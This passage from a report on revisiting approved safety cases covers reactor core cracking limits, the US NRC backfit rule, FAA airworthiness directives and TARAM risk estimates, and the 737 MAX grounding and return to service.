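| Two or more cracks | 49 | 300 |

There is a good argument that EDF and ONR had learned that a simple total of cracked bricks was a poor measure of danger. A brick with one crack open by less than 6 mm behaves almost like an intact brick, and on these figures roughly 600 of the 781 bricks would be like this. The old case had separate limits for more serious damage, including 100 bricks with a single crack wider than 12 mm and 180 with two cracks. The core EDF predicted for the end of the six months would still have met both.

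EDF also made some of its assumptions harsher. It included the rocking of the building in an earthquake, which earlier models had not captured properly, and cut the assumed strength of some joints between bricks by up to 45%. At ONR's request, it updated its predictions for reactor 3 with new inspection results from reactor 4. It estimated that a severe earthquake might add 100 bricks with two or more cracks, bringing their total to about 150, half the tolerance level.

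The best evidence for the revised approach came from a test on reactor 4. ONR had already let that reactor run for about four months, until its core was in a similar state to reactor 3's at shutdown. Inspectors then found that the cracking was within EDF's predictions, which now included the mechanism EDF had previously missed.

The opposing argument is that EDF exceeded a limit and then obtained permission under a case without that limit. Rita Holmes, who chaired the local stakeholder group, objected that the reactor had "failed to back up its current safety case". She told The Ferret, a Scottish investigative news site, that a great deal was at stake if the experts were wrong again. Her argument has some force, because the predicted total of 781 was above the old tolerance level as well as the old operational limit. EDF's stated strategy was to justify more damage as the core aged, so critics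 could reasonably ask what result would have led it to stop.

ONR's structural specialist noted that EDF had shown no margin beyond 1,331, and wrote that EDF's method was "approaching its limit of viability". Any later case would have to identify the main uncertainties and try to quantify their combined effect.

The technical case for the change seems sound. EDF explained its error, tested the correction on another reactor and accepted a short operating period followed by an inspection. But the revision removed the early warning that had exposed the error. A six-month time limit offers some of the same protection, though it relies more on the prediction for those six months being right. In April 2021 ONR allowed each of the two reactors to run for about six more months, as a final period before EDF removed the fuel (ONR, 2021).

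### The US backfit rule

The reactors in Belgium and Scotland were already shut, and the operators had to persuade their regulators to let them restart. In the United States, the backfit rule, section 50.109 of the NRC's regulations, sets out how the NRC must justify asking a licensed plant to do more than its existing requirements. The rule applies when a new regulation, or a new interpretation of an old one, would make an operator change a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation.

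The NRC normally has to show that the change would substantially increase the overall protection of the public or of national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. A slight improvement does not qualify, even if it is cheap.

Suppose a flood barrier would halve a plant's chance of a severe accident from 2 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. If the accident would cost $100 billion, the barrier prevents an expected loss of $1 million a year, or $20 million over 20 years without discounting. On that basis alone, a $50 million barrier would fail the cost test. The result depends almost entirely on the estimated chance of the flood, and TEPCO's engineers and the government's seismologists could not agree on that chance for Fukushima. A cost test is therefore least reliable for rare natural hazards, where the old estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

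The rule has exceptions, partly for this reason. The NRC doesn't need to weigh costs if a change is necessary to bring a plant into compliance with its licence or existing rules, if it is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or if the NRC is redefining what adequate protection means. In those cases the NRC must document its reasons, and it must require any change needed for adequate protection. A federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it could have let the NRC consider costs even when deciding what protection was adequate. The NRC issued a corrected version the next year.

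Adequate protection has no numerical definition, so the commissioners have to judge what counts. Their response to new evidence then depends largely on whether they think it shows a threat to the minimum level of safety or an opportunity to improve a plant that is already safe enough. The IAEA's draft guidance on periodic reviews similarly distinguishes corrective actions from safety improvements.

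In March 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of power with measures including portable pumps and generators, which it considered necessary for adequate protection. On the same day, it sent operators a formal request for information. They had to recalculate the earthquake and flood hazards at their sites using the methods the NRC would apply to a new reactor. If a recalculated hazard was greater than the one the plant was designed for, they had to describe interim measures and assess the plant further.

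The request required operators to recalculate hazards and report the results, but it did not change what their plants had to withstand, so it was not a backfit. The NRC could therefore collect the evidence before deciding whether it justified new equipment. Japan had lacked this step before 2011. At many American sites, at least one recalculated hazard exceeded the original design assumption.

The NRC's staff then drafted a permanent rule on extreme events that would have required plants to protect their emergency equipment against the recalculated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. The final rule still required portable equipment, but operators had to protect it only against natural events of the size assumed in the plant's original design. The majority did not consider the broader requirement necessary for adequate protection at every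 plant, and preferred to deal with individual sites through the information requests. Commissioner Jeff Baran objected that plants would be preparing for outdated hazards calculated decades earlier.

The majority's objection to uniform rules was reasonable, since a recalculated flood may threaten one plant and be trivial for another. Many operators had also assessed their equipment against the new figures. But a plant's owner could now have a better estimate of a hazard without any general duty to design for it. The NRC would have to justify each further change site by site.

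The backfit rule may change. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, with final rules due by November 2026. Among other things, he told it to set stringent thresholds for requiring changes to a reactor's design once construction is under way. That would extend the thinking behind the backfit rule to an earlier stage of a plant's life and make it harder for the NRC to act on new evidence during construction.

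## From defect report to airworthiness directive

An airworthiness directive (AD) is a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in an aircraft type, engine, propeller or appliance. The FAA typically issues several hundred a year, so reopening an approved design is routine in aviation. The legal standard is also lower than the one the NRC must normally meet under the backfit rule. The FAA must find that a product is unsafe and that others like it probably have the same problem, but it doesn't have to show that the improvement justifies its cost.

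The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, a 2025 draft, uses a fictional case to show how the process starts. A manufacturer reports smoke and sparks from the passenger entertainment system's control box, above the cabin ceiling. A capacitor in the box had short-circuited because of a design flaw, and the failure had burned through a container meant to stop fire from spreading. An FAA engineer searches the records and finds eight more short circuits in the same kind of box.

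### What manufacturers must report

Section 21.3 of the federal aviation regulations requires ACME to make that report. A company that holds a type certificate must tell the FAA about any failure, malfunction or defect in its product that it determines has caused one of 13 listed occurrences. These include fires caused by faulty equipment, engine failures, toxic gas in the cabin and faults that interfere with normal control of the aircraft. The company must also report a defect that has got past its quality system and could cause one of these occurrences, even if none has happened yet.

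The company must report a failure within 24 hours, with some allowance for weekends and holidays, unless it blames the failure on improper maintenance or use. The 24 hours begin only when the company determines that a reportable failure has occurred, so it can delay its report by investigating slowly. The FAA has some protection against such delays because it also receives reports from airlines and air traffic controllers and learns of defects from accident investigations.

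### The first sorting of reports

Under the FAA's internal order *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data*, a senior engineer, or preferably a group of engineers from different disciplines, then decides whether the hazard needs immediate action. They also check whether an existing directive covers it, whether other products share it and whether someone could have tampered with the aircraft's systems electronically. If the risk is negligible, the report stays on file so engineers can look for trends and reconsider it if new information arrives.

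Software used to do some of this sorting. Under an earlier version of the order, the FAA's *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2012), the software searched incoming reports for words such as "fire" and set aside those that did not seem to describe a hazard. It did not screen manufacturers' mandatory reports. The FAA has since retired the tool.

If the hazard is urgent, the FAA can issue a directive before engineers finish the risk analysis, though they must still complete it afterwards. ACME's box has burned through once without causing an accident, so it would more likely go to an engineer for a full analysis first.

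### Fleet risk and individual risk

For airliners and business jets, that engineer uses TARAM. The method starts with the chain of events from a fault to a disaster. In ACME's case, a capacitor short-circuits, the box burns through, nearby material catches fire and the crew cannot control the fire. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review by a committee of outside experts, reduces the calculation to three factors: how many failures to expect, how likely each is to end in an unsafe outcome, and how severe that outcome would be.

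The draft handbook divides these factors into seven variables. The values below are invented.

| Variable | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| F, frequency | How often a box burns through | Once per million flight hours |
| U, utilisation | Flying time per aircraft | 3,000 hours a year |
| Σ, number of aircraft | Size of the affected fleet | 400 |
| T, time | Remaining service | 10 years |
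| CP, conditional probability | Chance that a burn-through causes a fatal accident | 5% |
| FIR, fatal injury ratio | Chance that each person on board dies in such an accident | 1 |
| EO, exposed occupants | People on board | 180 |

Fleet risk is the total harm to expect over the remaining life of the fleet if nobody corrects the defect:

Fleet risk in deaths = F × U × Σ × T × CP × FIR × EO

The 400 aircraft will fly 12 million hours, during which 12 boxes should burn through. Each burn-through has a 5% chance of causing an accident, so the expected totals are 0.6 accidents and 108 deaths. The draft guideline sets the threshold for mandatory action at three deaths.

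For aircraft with fewer than 150 people on board, engineers leave EO out of the formula and use a guideline of 0.02. If an accident would kill everyone on board, 0.02 means one expected accident in 50 such fleets. The two guidelines are equivalent at 150 people, since 0.02 × 150 is three. A limit based only on deaths would allow three times as many crashes of a 50-seat aircraft as of a 150-seat one.

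Individual risk is the chance that a person on board dies in each hour of flight:

Individual risk = F × CP × FIR

In the invented case this is 5 in 100 million, half the guideline of 1 in 10 million. The average passenger therefore faces little danger, but the fleet will fly so many hours that the defect is unacceptable for the fleet.

The reverse can happen in a small or ageing fleet, where total risk may be low but individual risk high. If two of these aircraft had one year left in service and a burn-through rate four times as high, the expected number of deaths would be only about 0.2. But individual risk would be twice the guideline, and the people on those two aircraft would have good reason to object if the FAA considered only the total. Engineers also calculate the higher individual risk for identifiable groups of flights, such as those that depart with a piece of equipment out of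 service.

Several of these inputs can be hard to estimate. If a failure has already occurred, the engineer can estimate its rate by dividing the number of occurrences by the hours flown. If it has never occurred, the draft suggests dividing 0.693 by the hours flown. At that rate, there would have been a 50% chance of seeing no failures by now. The FAA bases FIR on the record of past events of the same kind, including those in which everyone survived. The engineer might estimate the chance that one failure leads to another from service records or tests, or use judgement if neither exists.

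A design error is different because every aircraft of that type has it all the time. The engineer therefore can't estimate risk from how often the defect occurs, and has to use the frequency of another event that makes it dangerous, such as a sensor failure. The same difficulty would arise in a fleet-risk estimate for an AI model, since every copy shares the same flaws.

Metal fatigue also needs a different calculation, because cracks become more likely as an aircraft ages. Engineers usually forecast how many aircraft will develop cracks by fitting a Weibull distribution, a statistical curve that allows the failure rate to rise with age. They then multiply that number by the chance that a crack isn't found in time, which is generally very small for structural cracks. Under the draft, engineers should not assume that every crack will go undetected.

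This reflects a wider FAA rule that engineers should use their best estimates rather than deliberately cautious ones. The FAA reasons that inflated risk estimates could divert limited resources from worse defects. That makes sense for an agency comparing hundreds of problems, but it leaves less protection if a best estimate is wrong. In Belgium, by contrast, Electrabel was deliberately cautious when it assumed that its reactor vessels shared the unexplained weakness of the VB395 steel.

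### How the result sets the deadline

The expected number of deaths in the invented fleet is 10.8 a year, or about 2.7 over 90 days. The FAA can compare the 90-day figure with the 90-day risk of other defects to decide which to work on first.

The FAA also calculates how long the fleet can fly before the expected deaths reach three. Here that is about 101 days, starting when the FAA decides that corrective action must be mandatory. In that time the manufacturer must design a fix, the FAA must issue the directive, and airlines must get the parts and install them. Airlines install them at different times, so without better information engineers count half the period that the directive allows toward the 101 days.

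A redesigned box could easily take longer than 101 days, so the FAA would probably need an interim measure, such as ordering airlines to keep the entertainment system switched off. If that took effect after 30 days and removed 90% of the risk, the fleet could fly for about two years before reaching three expected deaths. That would give the manufacturer time to test the new box properly.

Under the draft, the acceptable number of deaths is a maximum, and engineers should correct the defect as soon as reasonably practical, even if the calculation allows longer. The limit falls to one expected death if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger flight.

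A high individual risk can make the case more urgent. If the risk is above 1 in a million per flight hour, the draft advises the FAA to consider urgent action and to keep passenger flights to a minimum. If it is above 1 in 100,000, the aircraft should not carry commercial passengers, even briefly. The invented defect's risk is one-twentieth of the first level. These figures are only guidance. According to the National Academies, only the head of the FAA can decide to ground an aircraft, and no specific threshold determines the decision. After a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in 2018, for example, the FAA produced a TARAM estimate but let the type keep flying.

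### What the National Academies found

The committee thought TARAM's basic structure was reasonable, including its measures of risk and use of causal chains. The committee mainly criticized the FAA for treating the results as more certain than the evidence allowed. The guidance compared a single estimate, with no range around it, to a guideline.

In the ACME example, a single estimate of the burn-through rate would be good enough to decide whether to correct the defect, but a poor guide to how quickly. Suppose the fleet has flown a million hours and one box has burned through. The best estimate is one per million hours, but a standard 90% confidence interval runs from about one-twentieth of that rate to nearly five times it. Expected deaths over the life of the fleet would then range from about 5 to 510. The FAA should act in either case, but it could have anywhere from three weeks to more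 than five years before expected deaths reach three.

The National Academies also found no proper way of estimating how reliably pilots, cabin crew and mechanics would respond to a failure, and recommended better methods for software. The lack of a method for human behaviour is serious because the chance that a fault becomes fatal often depends on what the crew does in the next few seconds. An engineer might have to guess that chance, yet it affects the final risk as much as a failure rate based on years of data.

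Other weaknesses were organisational. The FAA had no formal TARAM training course and, after the engineer who developed the method retired, only one recognised expert. Its offices did not all use the same method. Manufacturers and airlines held much of the data, but no explicit agreement obliged them to provide it on time, and requests to a shared safety database could take months. The handbook dated from 2011 and relied on accident rates from 2002 to 2006. The committee made 13 recommendations, most with deadlines of 6 to 18 months.

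The FAA has acted on some of them. The FAA's *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023) replaced the 2012 order and lists changes based on the review. It also implements a 2020 law that requires the FAA to tell Congress about TARAM findings after certain fatal accidents, if the agency will probably need to issue a directive. To address uncertainty, a later amendment advises engineers to test how much their results change under different assumptions, particularly if the hazard is severe or the risk is above two-thirds of the guideline. This is only advice, because the order reserves "must" for requirements and uses "should" here.

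The current order has firmer rules on checking. Someone who did not perform the risk analysis must review it before the FAA decides what to do. Engineers must also share data on flight controls and pilots' responses with certification staff, so that those staff can test the assumptions they made when they approved the design. The data-sharing rule is probably the more important change for reopening a safety case, because certification staff can use what they learn from one defect to correct an assumption that other approvals may rely on.

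The FAA released the draft handbook for comment in March 2025. Dickstein (2025), in *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment*, expects it to influence how the agency assesses other products, including replacement parts. The draft explains how to test high and low values, but recommends varying only one or two inputs and not setting them all to their worst values at once. Combining worst cases can mislead, as the draft says, but the National Academies had criticised the FAA for testing inputs one at a time and wanted it to estimate the combined effect of all the main uncertainties. The draft's main text still has no separate method for software or human reliability.

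### The review board and the legal test

The engineer takes the analysis to a Corrective Action Review Board of FAA specialists in design, flight testing, production and maintenance. The board must consider any hazard above two-thirds of the risk guideline and any proposal for mandatory action, whatever the calculated risk. If the board cannot reach a consensus, the manager of the responsible office decides. If the FAA takes no action on a risk above the guideline, that manager must sign a memo accepting the risk. Later reviewers then at least have a record of the decision and the name of the person who made it, which they lack for many dismissed defeaters.

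The manufacturer usually proposes the fix. The FAA can accept it, reject it or develop an alternative, and must develop one itself if the manufacturer is unwilling or has gone out of business. Engineers compare possible fixes by how well and how quickly they would reduce the risk, and by their complexity and cost. Cost can therefore influence which fix the FAA chooses, even though it is not part of the legal test for acting.

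That test is in section 39.5 of the regulations. The FAA issues a directive when it finds that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. The second requirement distinguishes a directive from an order to repair one aircraft. If a mechanic had damaged the wiring in a single ACME aircraft, the FAA would have little reason to involve the rest of the fleet, whereas a flaw in the design of the box would give it a reason to cover every aircraft that has one. If the cause were a bad batch of capacitors, the directive might apply only to certain serial numbers.

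The TARAM calculation is one of several factors in the first part of the test and does not restrict the FAA's authority to find a condition unsafe, according to the agency's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, a draft policy statement published with the handbook. The FAA can also act when the calculated risk is below the guideline, for instance if a fault would add too much to the crew's work during a busy part of the flight.

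### What a directive contains

A directive identifies the affected products, often by model, serial number or part number, and describes the unsafe condition. It then sets out the required action, often an inspection, a repair, a new part, a software update or a change to the flight manual. The FAA frequently requires airlines to follow a manufacturer's existing service bulletin, which until then was voluntary.

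The deadline can be a date, a number of flight hours or a number of flights, depending on how the defect develops. A date suits corrosion, which continues while an aircraft is parked, and a number of flights suits fatigue cracks, which often grow with each takeoff and landing. A directive can also set interim limits that end once the operator makes a permanent repair. For the ACME aircraft, it might require airlines to switch off the entertainment system within 10 days and replace the box within a year. Airlines could switch the system on again once they had replaced the box.

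An operator that flies an aircraft without complying with an airworthiness directive breaks the law on every flight. But anyone may propose an alternative method of compliance, or a different deadline, if it provides an acceptable level of safety. An airline might need an alternative if, for example, it has already modified the wiring and the standard instructions no longer fit. The FAA's *Alternative Methods of Compliance (AMOC)* (2026) explains to agency staff how to handle these proposals. The FAA can also let a noncompliant aircraft fly to a place where mechanics can do the work.

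There are three main ways to issue a directive, and the choice depends on how long the FAA can afford to wait:

| Type | Public comment | When the FAA uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Before the final rule | The risk allows time for the full process |
| Immediately adopted | After publication | The FAA cannot wait for comments, but the danger does not require an emergency order |
| Emergency | No opportunity before it takes effect | The risk is unacceptably high and operators must act at once |

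For an ordinary directive, the FAA publishes a proposal and considers comments before adopting a final rule. In their comments, airlines and manufacturers can point out that a deadline is unrealistic or that the proposed fix would cause another problem. An immediately adopted directive becomes binding before the FAA considers comments. The FAA sends an emergency directive directly to the known owners and operators, who must comply once they receive it. It used one to ground the 787 in 2013.

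### The Airbus A320 directive of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, where several people went to hospital. Airbus identified one possible contributing factor as a malfunction in an elevator aileron computer, which helps control pitch and roll. It concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the computer needed to control the aircraft.

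Airbus warned airlines on 28 November, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which is responsible for the A320's design approval, issued an emergency directive the same day. EASA was concerned that in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Once the directive took effect, airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, although EASA allowed a few flights without passengers to reach a maintenance base. The FAA issued its own emergency directive for US aircraft.

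About 6,000 aircraft were affected, more than half of the A320 family in service. One incident was enough for regulators to act because the suspected weakness was in a particular combination of software and hardware, and every aircraft with that combination could have the same fault. This easily met the second part of the FAA's legal test. They did not need to wait for a second aircraft to pitch down to calculate a more reliable failure rate.

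For most of the aircraft, the fix was to return to an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. Airbus said on 1 December that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed work. It could move this quickly because the earlier version had already been approved and used in service, whereas Boeing had to design and certify a new battery system before the 787 could fly again. Some older A320s could not use the software fix and had to wait longer for different hardware.

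## The 737 MAX grounding and return to service

The 737 MAX, an update of Boeing's best-selling airliner, entered service in 2017. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. New flight-control software had pushed the nose down both times. The FAA knew of the hazard about a week after the Indonesian crash, but it let the aircraft keep flying until after the Ethiopian crash, then grounded it for 20 months. Unlike Airbus with the A320, Boeing had no earlier software to go back to when it had to fix the aircraft.

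### What the software did

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. In a few unusual manoeuvres, for example close to a stall, this made the control column lighter to pull than the regulations allow, so Boeing added MCAS to correct the feel. If the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air) rose too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this without any command from the pilots, but only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. The MAX would not meet the regulations without MCAS or a comparable system (FAA, 2020).

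The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in ordinary flight. One command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt the command with the switches on their control wheels that move the stabiliser. But each time they released the switches, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it could issue another full command. After several commands, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column. To stop MCAS altogether, they had to use two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor.

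Boeing counted the pilots as the backup to the single sensor, so it did not regard the sensor as a single point of failure. Under FAA guidance, a pilot should recognise a runaway stabiliser and react within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority's staff, revealed that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds to react in a simulator in 2012, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement, so most airline pilots did not know the system existed.

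The analysis behind the approval had other gaps. During flight testing, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, but the company did not redo its assessment of what would happen if sensors failed. Boeing also assumed that repeated false activations would be no worse than one.

The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not, according to Courthouse News's report on a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's Inspector General. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in its certification documents. Different groups at the FAA each had part of the information, and the panel thought this made the system's implications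 hard to recognise.

### The Lion Air crash and the emergency directive

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a replacement sensor that was out of calibration after an earlier repair. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. An extra pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of those switches. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

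Indonesian investigators shared preliminary flight data with the FAA on 4 November. Three days later the FAA issued an emergency directive. It told crews how to recognise the effects of a false sensor reading and required them to follow a revised runaway stabiliser procedure, but it did not name MCAS. The FAA described the directive as an interim measure and told Boeing to change the software.

The FAA concluded that, in the meantime, an average crew with no prior knowledge of the fault could identify it and handle it using existing procedures, because the crew on 28 October had managed. That flight was weak evidence about a normal crew of two, because a third pilot had helped. The crew that crashed had faced the same fault in the same aircraft.

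The directive therefore depended on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly and in time, which the crash had just put in doubt. Pilots now had better instructions, but the FAA had no test showing that these were enough. The 787's battery enclosure was a better remedy in this respect, because it did not depend on the assumption that had failed.

### The estimate of 15 more crashes

On 3 December 2018 FAA engineers completed a TARAM risk analysis of the MAX. They estimated that, even with the emergency directive, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS, killing more than 2,900 people. The calculation assumed that the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft, that its lifetime would be 30 years, and that each crash would kill everyone on board and a few people on the ground. It also assumed that only one in 100 pilots would fail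 to respond properly to a false activation.

The FAA's decision that winter concerned a much smaller fleet and a much shorter period than the alarming figure of 15 crashes did. The agency expected a fix by July 2019, and the fleet was less than a tenth of its planned size. If all 4,800 planned aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean about one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. At that rate, a fleet of 387, the number in service by March 2019, would have had roughly a 2% chance of a crash between early December and July.

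This makes the FAA's decision easier to understand, although a 2% chance of a fatal airline crash from one known defect is still high. It amounts to between four and five expected deaths, well above the limit of one that the FAA's 2025 draft handbook sets for preventing a repeat crash, though engineers were using an older handbook in 2018.

The estimated chance of a crash also depends directly on how many crews are assumed to fail to respond properly. If it were one in ten instead of one in 100, the chance of a crash by July would rise to about 20%. The House committee considered one in 100 far too optimistic, given that a Boeing test pilot had failed in a simulator. One of the two Lion Air crews that had faced the fault had crashed.

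### Why the FAA let the aircraft keep flying

Boeing told the FAA and airlines that the existing design was acceptable while it prepared an improvement. In late November one of its officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that the fix might take "six weeks-ish" and that regulators were certifying MCAS and the trained pilot as parts of one system. In December Boeing gave the FAA a presentation that listed several failures it had not analysed or had not reassessed after changing MCAS. Boeing concluded that none of these omissions broke the rules.

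An FAA office in Seattle reached a similar conclusion in a draft review in February 2019, finding no violations by Boeing but noting assumptions that could be improved. Both reviews were mainly about whether Boeing had complied with the certification requirements. But a company can meet every requirement and still rely on a false premise, and after a crash the FAA needed to know whether the premise about pilots was true.

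Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision in an interview with the House committee's staff. He said relying on one sensor had not seriously concerned him because the design philosophy was based on the assumption that pilots would intervene. He also said he did not know the details of the December estimate. The National Academies later stressed that the FAA's Administrator and senior staff need to see and understand such results.

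Steve Dickson, who became Administrator in August 2019, told Congress that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made the estimate. He later acknowledged in writing that the FAA had known that a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down. In February 2019 FAA officials described the crash to two congressional leaders as a "one-off". They had some basis for this, since the crash involved a badly calibrated sensor and poor maintenance records. But a bird strike can also damage a sensor and produce a false reading, so a similar failure could happen without another bad repair.

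Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the FAA. The House committee accused it of "grossly insufficient oversight" and of being too close to Boeing. In 2023 the Inspector General found that the FAA's response to the two crashes was consistent with its own procedures, according to HSToday. He also found that those procedures left a lot to engineers' judgement and that the agency lacked data on how pilots react in abnormal situations. The two accounts are compatible, and if anything the Inspector General's is more worrying for other regulators, because officials could follow the procedures and still leave a dangerous aircraft in service.

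### The Ethiopian crash and the order of the groundings

On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor had given false readings and MCAS had activated four times, but nobody outside the investigation could know this yet.

China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries followed on 12 March, and EASA extended the ban across the European Union that day. Canada grounded it on 13 March, shortly before the United States. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) also states that the United States acted after China, the EU and Canada.

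These countries broke with normal practice in March 2019 by acting without waiting for the FAA's advice. Under international rules, the country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft is responsible for identifying unsafe conditions and telling the others. Each country then decides what to do about the aircraft on its own register. Most regulators rely heavily on the original approval, which saves them thousands of hours of repeated work but means they can all inherit the same mistake.

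On the evening of 12 March, the FAA still said it had no basis for a grounding and that no foreign regulator had provided data to justify one. According to the Associated Press' *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023), some of the agency's own engineers in Seattle recommended grounding the aircraft during the investigation because the crashes looked similar. One engineer's preliminary estimate put the chance of another crash at more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allowed. But AVweb, quoting the Inspector General, notes that early information about the aircraft's configuration suggested that MCAS might not have been involved.

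On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed Bahrami the flight paths of both aircraft on the same chart, and they matched closely. Investigators had also found a part of the wing mechanism that showed the flaps were retracted, the position in which MCAS can operate. Bahrami recommended a grounding to the acting Administrator, Dan Elwell, and the FAA issued the order that afternoon.

*U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* reports that FAA officials were frustrated that other countries had grounded the aircraft before anyone had data linking the crashes. But the FAA already had reason to doubt the aircraft before the Ethiopian crash, which weakens their complaint. It knew of a defect, the fix was unfinished, and it had made its own estimate of future deaths. Two fatal crashes in a fleet of fewer than 400 nearly new aircraft were also strong evidence of a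 problem, even without a proven link. In effect, the FAA wanted evidence that the MAX was unsafe before grounding it, whereas the foreign regulators grounded it until they had evidence that it was safe.

The delay lasted only three days, and no further MAX crashed. The Inspector General still recommended that the FAA document how it makes such decisions, including whether to ground a fleet.

### Twenty months to return

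Boeing first focused on when MCAS should activate and reset. The FAA later widened the review to the whole system that automatically adjusts the stabiliser, and identified seven issues that Boeing had to address.

The new software compares the two sensors and prevents MCAS from using their readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It lets MCAS activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, instead of any number of times. It also limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that the pilots can still keep the nose up with the column. Boeing also corrected the warning that tells pilots when the sensors disagree. That warning had worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

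Two of the problems had not caused either crash. The wider review found a very unlikely computer fault that could also have moved the stabiliser and left pilots little time to respond. Boeing added a check between the two flight computers to prevent this. Boeing also found that some of the stabiliser's wiring did not meet the separation rules, and had to change it.

The most important change was to remove the failed premise from the safety argument. The FAA now required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the pilots carry out an emergency procedure. Better training was still necessary, but as an additional protection.

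Boeing had also changed its position on training. In January 2019 it had proposed that reading about MCAS was enough for pilots moving from the previous 737. The FAA eventually required every airline pilot to complete ground and flight training before flying the modified aircraft. Pilots and regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union jointly tested the training and procedures.

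More than 40 FAA engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff worked on the review full time, and the agency spent over 60,000 hours on it. The FAA itself made all the findings about whether the new design complied with the rules, instead of delegating some of them to Boeing employees as it normally would. A separate board of experts who had played no part in the original approval also examined the changes.

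The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, the same question that the original approval had got wrong. This finding counts significantly against the process, because the tests were supposed to provide independent evidence. The new design relies much less on a quick reaction, so the problem matters less.

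The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020 and issued an airworthiness directive setting the conditions for return. Before flying an aircraft again, its operator had to install the new software, change the wiring, update the flight manual, test both sensors and complete a flight without passengers. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) states that the agency kept the power to issue the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, a task it had previously delegated to Boeing. The FAA did not let Boeing issue these certificates again until September 2025, and then only in alternate weeks.

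Other regulators no longer treated the FAA's approval as sufficient. EASA did its own review and cleared the MAX to fly again in January 2021. It let crews silence a false stall warning, which the FAA's procedures did not permit, and Canada made a similar change. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. These separate reviews added time and cost, but they gave airlines and passengers a second opinion on the aircraft's safety, which the FAA had already misjudged once.

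### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, and two of its provisions closely address what went wrong with MCAS. The first requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can operate a safety-critical function without a command from the crew, including how it might fail. The second requires the FAA to check the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates a finding of compliance for critical features of an airliner.

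Most of the act concerns the first approval of a design, but some of it affects the reopening of an approval. It required the National Academies' review of TARAM and requires the FAA to report some TARAM findings to Congress. If that reporting requirement had existed in December 2018, the estimate of 15 crashes might have reached people outside the Seattle office before March 2019.

The law barred the FAA from approving new airliners after December 2022 if they lacked a modern crew-alerting system. Two unfinished versions of the MAX would have missed the deadline, so Congress exempted them. In return, it required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false warnings on both the new versions and existing MAX aircraft. The exemption had some safety value because it kept the alerting system consistent across the MAX family, but it also showed how hard it is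 to impose a new standard on a design that airlines have already ordered.

The next serious failure was in manufacturing, whereas the reform law had concentrated on design. On 5 January 2024 a door panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX at 16,000 feet. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, according to a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that should have held the panel in place.

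The FAA grounded similar aircraft "within hours", according to a statement by its Administrator quoted by One Mile at a Time. Less than three weeks later, it approved an inspection process for their return. The FAA may have learned to act sooner, but this decision was also easier than the one in 2019 because the missing panel was obvious, the FAA could specify what to inspect, and pilots had no procedure that would keep a loose panel attached.

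### Other grounded aircraft

The FAA has grounded few airliner types, and it has used different evidence and conditions each time:

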